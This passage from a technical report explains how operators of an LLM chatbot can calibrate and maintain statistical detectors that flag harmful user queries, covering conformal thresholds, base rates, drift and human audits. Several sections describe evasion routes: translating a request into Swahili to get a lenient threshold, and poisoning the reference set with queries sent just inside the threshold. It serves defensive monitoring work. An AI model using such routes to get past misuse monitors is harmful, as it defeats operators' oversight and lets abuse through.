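The relative error is roughly 1/√l, where l is the number of calibration queries at or above the threshold, regardless of how many lie below it. A calibration set of 999 queries is just large enough for a target rate of 0.1%, but l is then 1, so the relative error is about 100%, and there is a 5% chance that the achieved rate exceeds 0.3%. An operator needs about 10,000 queries to get the same relative precision at 0.1% as 1,000 queries give at 1%.

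These figures also assume that the calibration queries are independent. Four hundred nearly identical complaints, like those after the earlier billing error, would provide little more information than one.

An operator who wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration queries, setting it at the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth gives 90% confidence that the achieved rate is at most 1%, though the average rate falls to 0.6%. With 4,000 queries, the 32nd-highest score gives the same confidence and an average rate of 0.8%.

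### When harmful queries are rare

Even a false positive rate of 1% produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare, as the earlier precision example showed. Suppose a larger service receives one million queries a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45.7%, the average that Feng and colleagues' best combination reached on MOOD:

| | Queries per day | Flagged |
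|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 457 |

Precision is 457 / 10,447, or about 4%. At one minute per query, checking a day's flags would take 174 hours, the work of about 22 people.

Better recall would help little. A monitor that caught all 1,000 harmful queries at the same false positive rate would have a precision of only 9%. With recall at 45.7%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half of the alarms to be real, and in practice a stricter threshold would also lower recall.

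In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of a computer network's intrusion detection system more than its recall does. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson assumed a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and a precision of 2%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real.

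Axelsson also thought that security staff would learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, even if they had time to check them all. His evidence came from studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and similar plants, not from experiments in computer security. These studies suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. The insurer receives about 25,000 messages a week. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor like the one above would flag about 250 harmless messages and 11 harmful ones. Staff could read these in under five hours, but precision would still be 4%, and they may no longer be reading carefully by the 200th harmless message.

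A second check on flagged queries is one way to raise precision. Of the 10,447 flagged queries, 4.4% are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all queries, so the second check starts from a much higher base rate. If it sends reviewers 90% of the harmful queries and 1% of the harmless ones, they see 411 harmful and about 100 harmless queries, a precision of 80%. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second check were a language model that also tended to flag harmless Swahili queries, it would remove few of the false alarms on Swahili.

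Rarity has the opposite effect on unflagged queries, where it makes the monitor's results look better. Of the 989,553 queries that the monitor passes, 0.055% are harmful, but the share among all queries is only 0.1%.

### Controlling false alarms in a batch

An operator who can wait for a batch of queries can limit the share of false alarms directly. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged queries that are in fact normal. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

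1. Compute the p-value of each of the m queries in the batch and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th lowest p-value is at most r·α/m.
3. Flag the r queries with the lowest p-values.

The threshold adapts to the batch and loosens when many queries have low p-values. Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unusually low set of calibration scores makes all of them too small at once. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets.

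Other ways of combining p-values can produce too many false alarms. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples with three new queries per calibration query, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm is actually 20.5%. An operator who wants to check each day for unusual traffic would need Bates and colleagues' corrected version of the test.

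Suppose the insurer applies Benjamini-Hochberg to a week's 25,000 messages with α = 10%. With 4,000 calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 63 messages have p-values that low. About six normal messages a week, or about 10% of 63, will score above every calibration message by chance. If only 20 unusual messages arrive, the procedure will probably flag none of them. With 40,000 calibration messages, seven messages with the smallest possible p-value would be enough.

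A low false discovery rate also doesn't mean that most flagged queries are harmful. A flagged query counts as a correct discovery if it did not come from the reference distribution, whether or not it is harmful. If the insurer has no Swahili in its calibration set and flags 100 harmless Swahili questions, all 100 count as correct, and precision for harmful queries could still be close to zero.

### When the mix of harmless queries changes

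The false positive rate is an average over groups of harmless queries, so it changes when their shares change. Suppose an operator sets the threshold for 1% false positives, and a new group then grows to 3% of harmless traffic. If the detector flags 98.4% of that group, as one monitor did with harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD, the overall rate becomes

0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 98.4% ≈ 3.9%

The combination with 45.7% recall flagged 97.8%, which also gives a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. In the example with a million queries a day, false alarms rise from 9,990 to about 39,000, and precision falls to just over 1%. Three-quarters of the false alarms come from about 3% of the harmless queries. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the argument, says that nobody can properly judge an anomaly detector without a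 well-founded idea of what normal behaviour is. Here the operator's idea of normal behaviour was right when it set the threshold but is now out of date.

Recalibrating on the new mix restores the 1% overall rate, but if nearly all queries in the new group score higher than all other harmless queries, the highest 1% of scores come entirely from that group. The detector then flags a third of the group and almost no other harmless queries. The new threshold is also much higher, so misuse in English that the detector used to flag now passes.

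If the operator knows each group's new share of traffic, it can weight the old calibration queries instead of collecting new ones. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites work by Tibshirani and colleagues that uses such weights to extend conformal p-values to shifted data. Queries from a group that has grown from 0.5% to 3% of traffic would get about six times their old weight. Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no queries from the group, and it leaves the same uneven treatment as recalibration does.

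### A threshold for each group

The remedy for uneven treatment is to compare each query only with calibration queries from its own group:

p(q) = (1 + number of calibration queries in the group of q that score at least as high) / (n_g + 1)

where n_g is the number of calibration queries in that group. The earlier proof applies within each group, so every group has a false positive rate of at most α on average, whatever its share of traffic.

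The cost is data, because each group now needs a calibration set of its own. If the insurer's 4,000 calibration messages divide in the same proportions as its cleaned log, a 1% target works out as follows:

| Group | Calibration messages | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation, in points | Time to collect 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, cover | 1,920 | 0.99% | 0.23 | under a day |
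| English, claims and bills | 1,600 | 1.00% | 0.25 | under a day |
| English, pasted letters | 320 | 0.93% | 0.54 | 4 days |
| Spanish | 140 | 0.71% | 0.70 | 8 days |
| Swahili | 20 | 0% | 0 | 8 weeks |

With 20 Swahili calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the detector would never flag anything in Swahili. The insurer should collect extra calibration messages for its small groups. Once each group has its own threshold, the calibration set no longer has to match the proportions of live traffic, as long as the messages within each group are a random sample of that group. Until the insurer has enough messages, it could use one threshold for several rare languages, but then only their combined false positive rate is guaranteed.

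Setting a separate threshold for each group equalises false-alarm rates, but recall can still differ between groups. If harmless Swahili messages have very scattered scores, their threshold will be high and harmful Swahili messages will pass easily. A user can also get the more lenient threshold by translating a request into Swahili or pasting it into a long letter. The insurer should therefore add harmless Swahili messages to the reference set, as in the MOOD experiment, and then use different ones to set the group's threshold. The threshold then has to rise much less to reach a 1% false-alarm rate.

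### Harmful queries in the calibration set

A harmful query in the calibration set can raise the threshold, which makes every kind of misuse harder to catch. It doesn't change any scores, unlike a harmful query in the reference set.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measure the effect. (Their "reference data" are a calibration set in the terms used here.) Suppose the set contains n₀ normal queries and n₁ harmful ones, and let b be the average share of the harmful ones that score at or below the threshold. Then

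false positive rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − b)

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 4,000 calibration messages are harmful. If all 20 score above the threshold, b is 0 and the rate is at most 0.5% instead of 1%, because they take up half of the 40 highest places. If all 20 look normal, b is 1 and the bound is 1.005%, almost unchanged. Fraud questions in polite English, which guard models tend to miss, therefore do little damage in a calibration set if the novelty detector misses them too.

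Bashari and colleagues tested this on six collections of images in which ordinary photographs were the normal class. The target rate was 1%, and the same share of outliers had entered both the detector's training data and the calibration set. The table compares three ways of treating the calibration set with leaving it as it was, for the same detector:

| Outliers in the calibration set | False positive rate if left as it was | Extra outliers caught with all outliers removed | False positive rate after deleting the highest scores | Extra outliers caught after labelling the 50 highest scores |
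|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 2.7% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 3.6% | 79% |

With a clean calibration set, the detector could have caught almost twice as many outliers as it did at 5% contamination. But deleting the highest scores without checking them sets the threshold too low, because some of them belong to unusual but normal examples. If the insurer had a clean set of 4,000 and deleted the top 40 scores as suspicious, its new threshold would be close to the old 80th-highest score, and the detector would flag about 2% of normal messages.

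Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples and removing only the real outliers recovered most or all of the loss, while the false positive rate stayed at 0.8% to 1.0%. Labelling 50 random examples instead was useless for a 1% target, because it left at most 50 clean examples for calibration and that target requires at least 99.

The insurer can do the same by having staff read the 40 highest-scoring calibration messages, remove the misuse, and keep any harmless oddities, such as a hospital bill pasted twice. This takes less than an hour and catches high-scoring misuse that the guard models missed. The theoretical result covers up to α(n + 1) labels, which is 40 here, although the method also worked with more in the experiments. The analysis assumes that nobody has planted outliers to move the threshold.

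### Different thresholds for different actions

A false alarm costs almost nothing if the operator only logs the query, a minute or so if a reviewer reads it, and a customer's patience if the chatbot refuses to answer. The operator can compare the same p-value with a different limit for each action. These are possible limits for the insurer, with 25,000 messages a week:

| Action | False positive rate | Harmless messages affected per week | Minimum calibration set | Set needed for a relative error of about a third |
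|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5% | 1,250 | 19 | 200 |
| Send to a reviewer | 1% | 250 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Restrict the answer | 0.1% | 25 | 999 | 10,000 |

The most severe action needs the most calibration data. With 4,000 messages, the insurer would set the strictest threshold at the fourth-highest score, and the achieved rate would have a relative error of about 50%.

If an operator looks at the calibration scores before choosing the thresholds, the Beta distribution no longer applies, because it assumes a rate fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues provide a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, so the operator can choose after seeing the scores. To be 90% confident that a threshold's false positive rate is at most 0.1%, an operator needs about 2,300 calibration queries when fixing that rate beforehand, and about 4,600 when using their bound.

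To decide how loose a threshold should be, the operator can ask what each extra false alarm buys. Feng and colleagues report average recall on MOOD at three false positive rates:

| Monitor | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

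At the service with a million queries a day, the full combination flags 14 harmless queries for each harmful one when the threshold is 0.5%. Loosening the threshold to 1% catches 93 more harmful queries and flags 4,995 more harmless ones, or about 54 for each additional harmful query. Going from 1% to 2% flags 185 more harmless queries for each additional harmful one. If a review takes a minute, finding each of these last harmful queries takes about three hours of work. That might be worthwhile for a plan to hurt someone, but hardly for spam.

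The best monitor also depends on the rate. At 2%, the guard with Mahalanobis distance alone is six points ahead of the full combination, while at 0.5% the three monitors with a novelty score are within about one point of each other. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the 1% figures here differ by up to 1.7 points from those in the paper's main results. But operators who want a loose threshold for review should compare monitors at the rate they plan to use rather than at 1%.

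The insurer can require both a low p-value and a high score from the guard model before the chatbot refuses a query. An unusual question in Swahili then goes to a reviewer, and the chatbot still answers it. Setting a separate threshold for each group requires much more data. A 0.1% limit for Swahili alone needs 999 harmless Swahili messages, which take about eight weeks to collect, and the threshold still depends on the single highest score among them.

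## Updating the reference set and the threshold

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while incoming queries resemble the calibration set, and queries to a live service soon change. An insurer's chatbot gets more questions in Swahili when the company starts selling policies in Kenya, and new kinds of questions when it adds a feature for photographing bills. Questions about travel cover peak in July and questions about renewals in December, so a reference set from March and April has few of either. Replacing the language model behind the chatbot can also change the queries, because customers may write longer messages once they notice that the new model can handle them.

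Such drift can mean that known queries arrive in a new mix, that customers ask harmless questions of a new kind, or that someone has found a new form of misuse. The operator should respond differently to each:

| Change | Example | Effect on the detector | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of known queries | The share of Spanish questions doubles | The overall false positive rate moves towards the Spanish rate | Redraw the calibration set |
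| New harmless kind | Questions about photographing bills | False alarms | Add reviewed examples to the reference set |
| New misuse | A new way to claim for treatment that never happened | Flags if the wording is unusual, misses if it is not | Keep it out of the reference set and give examples to the guard model |

### Detecting drift

A two-sample test checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. The insurer could compare a random sample of 1,000 messages from the weeks that supplied its reference set with a random sample of 1,000 from the past week. The reference set itself is unsuitable as the older sample because it over-represents small groups, so the test would report drift on the first day.

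One common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy. If k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two embeddings, the squared discrepancy is

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ run over the old sample and y and y′ over the new one. D is large when messages resemble others from their own period more than messages from the other period. If k is the dot product, D is simply the squared distance between the two average embeddings. To find out how large D would be by chance, the operator pools the 2,000 messages, splits them at random into two halves and recomputes D, then repeats this 999 times. If only four random splits give a D at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 5/1,000.

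The test cannot identify the kind of change because it uses only the embeddings. Suppose the centre of a group lies 1.0 from the average of all other messages. If the group's share of traffic rises by three percentage points, the average embedding moves by 0.03 and D rises by about 0.0009. D rises by the same amount whether Spanish questions go from 3.5% to 6.5% of traffic, or either questions about a new feature or a new form of misuse go from nothing to 3%.

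The test also misses rare changes. Twenty new fraud requests among a week's 25,000 messages would move the average by at most 0.0008 at that distance. If embeddings have a total variance of 0.3, spread over 50 directions, D rises by only about an eighth of its chance variation, even when the insurer compares two full weeks. A high p-value therefore doesn't rule out new misuse. With samples that large, the difference between a weekday and a Sunday may be highly significant, so a low p-value is only a reason to look at the messages.

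An operator who has already sorted messages into groups can check whether drift comes from a new mix of groups by reweighting the old messages to match the new group shares. If D then falls to chance level, the new mix explains the drift. If it doesn't, staff need to read some of the new messages that have few old neighbours. A novelty score can find these messages but can't replace reading them, since harmless messages can look as abnormal as harmful ones, as the medical questions did in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*.

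### One update cycle

Suppose the insurer has added its feature for photographing bills and updates the detector every four weeks. Between updates, it receives 100,000 messages, and the detector flags roughly 1,000 ordinary ones and 600 about the new feature. These numbers are again invented.

1. Review. Staff read the 1,600 flagged messages and 1,000 random messages that passed. They label each one as harmless and in scope, out of scope, or harmful. At a minute per message, this takes 43 hours.
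2. Admit. The insurer adds 100 of the harmless questions about the new feature, with at most two from any customer. It takes the other new entries from a random sample of recent traffic, screened in the same way as the original set.
3. Expire. Older messages leave the set to make room, but every group keeps its minimum of 500. Seasonal questions stay for 13 months, so that last December's renewals are still there this December.
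4. Redraw the calibration set. The insurer draws 4,000 random messages from the latest week and cleans them as it did the first time.
5. Recompute the threshold from the new calibration scores.
6. Test the new version on later messages and on the stored harmful test questions, with a separate false positive rate for each group.
7. Release it, and keep the old version ready. For a week, both versions score every message but only the old one acts on the result. The insurer stores each version's reference set, encoder and threshold together, so it can return to the old one within minutes.

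The admission step follows Feng and colleagues, who suggest that developers add anomalies to the training data after verifying that they are harmless. But flagged messages should not be the main source of new entries. They are the oddest in their groups, so a reference set that adds only these will gradually fill with unusual messages.

The insurer cannot keep the old threshold, because changing the reference set changes the scores. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) describes a method that retrains the scoring formula as staff find new outliers. Similarly, the version with a proven guarantee estimates errors only from inputs that arrived after the latest retraining.

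They also keep the old formula unless the new one is clearly better. In the terms used here, the new formula has to pass a larger share of normal inputs, by a margin of twice

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of normal examples and δ the accepted chance of error. With 4,000 examples and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. That may suit a detector that flags a fifth of normal inputs. The insurer's detector already passes 99%, so no new version could ever qualify.

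Comparing both versions on the same messages is far more sensitive. Suppose the old version flags 60 harmless test messages and the new one 40, with 30 in common. Then the old version alone flags 30 messages, and the new one alone flags 10. If both versions were equally likely to flag a harmless message, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The insurer should make the same comparison on harmful messages, since a reference set that has become too broad also produces fewer false alarms.

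### Fixed, sliding and growing sets

The insurer's cycle combines parts of three simpler policies. It could never change the set, keep only the latest few weeks, or keep adding messages without removing any:

| | Fixed set | Sliding window | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmless kinds | Flagged indefinitely | Normal after a few weeks | Normal once there are enough examples |
| Seasonal questions | Normal if the set included that season | Forgotten between seasons | Normal after the first season |
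| Questions about a discontinued product | Remain normal | Soon count as unusual | Remain normal |
| Misuse admitted by mistake | Stays, but does not increase | Leaves with the window | Accumulates |

Suppose reviewers miss one fraud request of the same unusual kind each month, and it enters the reference set. If the set only grows, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 will treat such requests as normal after ten months. If the set keeps only the last two months of queries, it holds at most about two of these requests, so the detector keeps flagging them. But the detector also flags every query on a legitimate topic that comes up once a month, because the set holds too few examples of that topic as well.

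Adding entries to a nearest-neighbour reference set also makes the detector more lenient, even if every entry is harmless. An extra entry can reduce the distance from a query to its k-th nearest neighbour but never increase it. If the threshold stays the same, false alarms and recall can fall but not rise, and the operator may welcome the drop in false alarms without noticing the drop in recall.

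When the encoder changes, the operator has to run every reference and calibration query through the new one and set a new threshold, because distances between vectors from two different encoders are meaningless. This takes little computing time for 14,000 short messages, but it requires the original text, which the operator may no longer have. An insurer that deletes messages after 90 days for privacy reasons and keeps only their embeddings would have to build a new reference set from recent traffic, and would lose last year's seasonal questions.

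### Adjusting the threshold between updates

A four-week cycle leaves the threshold unchanged while traffic moves. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a rule that adjusts it after every observation. They wrote it for prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown value with a chosen probability, but an operator can adapt it to a novelty detector. The detector flags a normal query if its conformal p-value is at most a(t), and then updates this level:

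a(t+1) = a(t) + g(α − err(t))

Here α is the target false positive rate, g is the step size, and err(t) is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a normal query that passes. With α = 1% and g = 0.005, four normal queries might change the level like this:

| Query | Level before | Result | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | Passes | 1.005% |
| 2 | 1.005% | Passes | 1.010% |
| 3 | 1.010% | False alarm | 0.515% |
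| 4 | 0.515% | Passes | 0.520% |

A lower level means a higher threshold. The single false alarm halves the level, and it takes 99 passes to undo the change. Gibbs and Candès used this step size with a target of 10%, where one error moves the level by only about a twentieth of its value. For a target of 1%, g = 0.0005 produces the same proportional change.

They prove that after T observations

|average err − α| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT)

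The proof needs no assumption about the traffic. When the level is below 0, the detector flags nothing, so the level rises. When it is above 1, the detector flags everything, so the level falls. Each step is smaller than g, so the level always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up all T steps gives

a(T+1) = a(1) + g(Tα − number of false alarms)

The left side is bounded, so the number of false alarms stays close to Tα. Starting at 1%, the insurer can be sure that its average false-alarm rate is within one percentage point of the target after about 20,000 normal messages (less than a week of traffic) with g = 0.005, or about 200,000 (about eight weeks) with g = 0.0005. The larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, a 2022 follow-up, gives a method that adapts to changes in the speed of drift,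 so the operator doesn't need to know that speed in advance.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four where a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level kept the error rate for these four near 10% throughout.

For a novelty detector, however, the rule has the same drawback as recalibrating on a new mix. If harmless Swahili questions become common, each false alarm lowers the level a(t), and the detector may stop flagging unusual messages in English even though its long-run average stays on target. Operators should therefore set a minimum for a(t) and take reaching it as a sign that the reference set needs new examples.

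The rule also requires staff to label each flagged query as a false alarm or a correct flag. They can skip the queries that pass, since nearly all are normal and counting a missed harmful one as normal raises the level by only gα. If the operator counts every flag as a false alarm without review, the rule holds the share of flagged queries at 1%, so a wave of misuse would raise the threshold.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods of this type assume someone reveals the true answer at every step. Recent work relaxes this assumption. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), for example, the system sees the true answer only when it declines to make a prediction and requests the answer.

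### Learning the threshold from reviewers

The adaptive rule limits false alarms but puts no limit on misses. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, do the reverse. By "false positive" they mean an outlier that the detector accepts as normal, which is a miss in the terms used here. Their method works as follows:

1. Begin with a threshold so low that staff review every query.
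2. Once a higher threshold is in use, have staff label every flagged query and a random share p of those that pass.
3. Estimate the share of outliers that each possible threshold would miss. An outlier from the random sample counts 1/p times, because it stands for others that nobody read.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the estimate plus a safety margin stays below the chosen limit.

The random sample, or audit, is essential for estimating recall. Suppose reviewers find 40 harmful messages among the flagged ones. They also read a random 20% of the messages that passed and find three more, which suggests that about 15 passed in total. The detector has missed about 15 of 55 harmful messages, or 27%. Without the audit, the insurer would know only about the 40 that were flagged and would conclude that the detector's recall was 100%.

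The safety margin determines how long the first step lasts. In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues use

margin = 0.5 × √( (c/N) × (ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)) )

where N is the number of confirmed outliers and δ = 0.2. The factor c equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of confirmed outliers that came from the audit. They fitted the constants by simulation because those in their proof were too cautious, so the proof does not strictly cover this version.

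With a limit of 5%, the method needs roughly 350 confirmed outliers before it can raise the threshold. In the simulations, collecting that many took 1,770 inputs when 20% were outliers and 14,167 when 2.5% were. If staff count only harmful messages as outliers and one message in 1,000 is harmful, the method would need about 354,000 messages. The insurer's staff would have to read every message for 14 weeks, which would take 5,900 hours at a minute per message.

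A smaller audit makes the problem worse. Vishwakarma and colleagues use p = 20%, which for the insurer means reading about 5,000 messages a week. Reading 1% instead would take about four hours a week. But for a detector that misses 5% of outliers, a margin of five percentage points would then require about 2,400 confirmed outliers instead of about 425. At 25 harmful messages a week, collecting them would take about two years.

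The guarantee also holds only while the outliers stay the same. When a new kind appears, the old labels dominate the estimate, so it doesn't show the change. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore test a version that uses only the latest confirmed outliers. If the estimated miss rate is clearly above the limit, this version starts again, with staff reviewing everything. A window of 5,000 outliers reacted quickly but left the threshold further from its best value, so they prefer 10,000. The insurer would need almost four years to collect even 5,000.

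The full method therefore suits a service where outliers are common, such as the medical scans that Vishwakarma and colleagues have in mind. An operator whose service is rarely misused can still use the audit, but without the guarantee. In the earlier example, the insurer's monitor misses 14 of 25 harmful messages a week. A random audit of 250 messages a week would find one of these misses about every seven weeks. If the insurer reads 3,000 messages over 12 weeks and finds nothing harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of passed messages are harmful, which still allows up to about 25 misses a week.

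The audit can find more missed messages by sampling suspicious messages at a higher rate. Suppose ten of the 14 missed messages are among the 5% that the guard model rates most suspicious. If the insurer reads 10% of that 5% and 0.5% of the rest, about 240 messages in total, it will find roughly one missed message a week. The estimate stays unbiased if each message is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every message must have some chance of selection, however, or the audit would never include a new form of misuse that the guard model also rates as safe.

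Each way of setting the threshold therefore depends on different labels:

| Method | Error it limits | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold, redrawn each cycle | False alarms | A recent random sample that staff have checked for misuse |
| Adaptive conformal update | False alarms, on average over a long period | A decision on each flagged query |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues' method | Misses, while outliers stay the same | Decisions on all flagged queries and a random share of the rest |

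### Persistent misuse and automatic admission

Reviewing messages takes time, so an operator may be tempted to automatically add every query that passes the detector to the reference set. Misuse that the detector misses then makes later misuse of the same kind look more familiar. A few customers who ask about false claims every week are enough to cause this, even if they don't intend to. Someone who knows how the system works could also deliberately shift what counts as normal by sending many queries just inside the threshold.

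Research on image detectors has moved towards memories that update automatically. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores the inputs that look most abnormal during use, without human review, and treats a new input as more abnormal if it resembles them. On CIFAR-100, with quite different images such as digits and textures as outliers, it missed 24.7% of outliers at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 53.7% for plain nearest-neighbour distance. The benefit was small or absent when the outliers resembled the normal images; on CIFAR-10, the share missed rose from 34.0% to 36.0%.

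For user queries, such a memory could reinforce its own mistakes. If the first unusual messages to arrive are harmless Swahili questions, they enter the memory of outliers and make every later Swahili question look more like an outlier. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) adds a second memory for the normal inputs that look most like outliers. On a chatbot, those are the messages a person should read first. *TINS* (2026) randomly resamples its memory of outlier descriptions because older entries can lose relevance as the outliers change. This keeps the memory varied, but it doesn't check whether the entries are harmful.

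Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how much damage automatic admission can do. Their detector flags anything further than a radius r from the mean of n stored points, and adds whatever it accepts. If all new points come from an attacker, i of them can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii in a growing set. In a set of fixed size, where each new point replaces an average one, they can move it by i/n radii. The growing set is harder to shift because each new point has less weight than the one before. With 10,000 stored points, an attacker would need at least this many:

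| Shift of the centre | Growing set | Fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 1,052 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 radii | 6,487 | 5,000 |
| 1 radius | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 3 radii | 190,855 | 30,000 |

The growing set is much safer only against large shifts. The 20 kinds of web server attack that Kloft and Laskov tested lay just 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and at that distance the two policies are almost equally easy to shift. Replacing the stored point nearest to each new one didn't help either, and in simulations this policy gave less protection as the number of dimensions grew.

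Limiting the attacker's share of new points is a much stronger defence. If that share is ν and ordinary users supply the rest, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts, because ordinary points keep pulling the centre back. A share of 5% can move it by 0.053 radii and a share of 15% by 0.18. The 20 attacks would therefore have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

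The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting ordinary points. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector may start to reject them, which increases the attacker's share of the stored points. Kloft and Laskov therefore hold new data back, for example for 24 hours, and measure the false positive rate before using them. If the rate exceeds a limit, the system returns to a safe state and stops updating. Their detector's false positive rate was normally 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a reasonable limit. With that limit and an attacker's share of 5%, the maximum expected shift of the centre is 0.058 radii.

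These experiments used 2,950 web requests recorded at a research institute, the closest data to live traffic in this evidence. Gibbs and Candès used data such as stock prices, while Vishwakarma and colleagues, Yamada and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used mainly images. None of these studies updated a detector on queries to a language model, so an operator has to treat their settings as starting points.

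For the insurer, 5.5% of a 10,000-message reference set is 550 messages, which one determined customer could send in a few days. If the set included at most two messages from each customer, supplying those 550 would take 275 customers. This limit is a real obstacle when customers have to log in with a policy number, but a weaker one at a free service where anyone can open several accounts.

A fixed core of trusted messages also limits an attacker's influence, regardless of who sends what. If staff have checked 80% of the set and those entries never change automatically, an attacker can control at most the other 20%. By the same formula, the centre can then move by at most 0.25 radii. The core will become outdated like any fixed set, so staff still have to revise it when the product changes.

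The formulas apply to detectors that measure distance from a mean. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 needs only ten examples of a kind of message to accept it. A cap of two messages per customer gives little protection here, because it only raises the number of customers needed to supply those examples from one to five. Operators of such a detector should have staff read every new cluster of ten or more similar messages before it enters the reference set.
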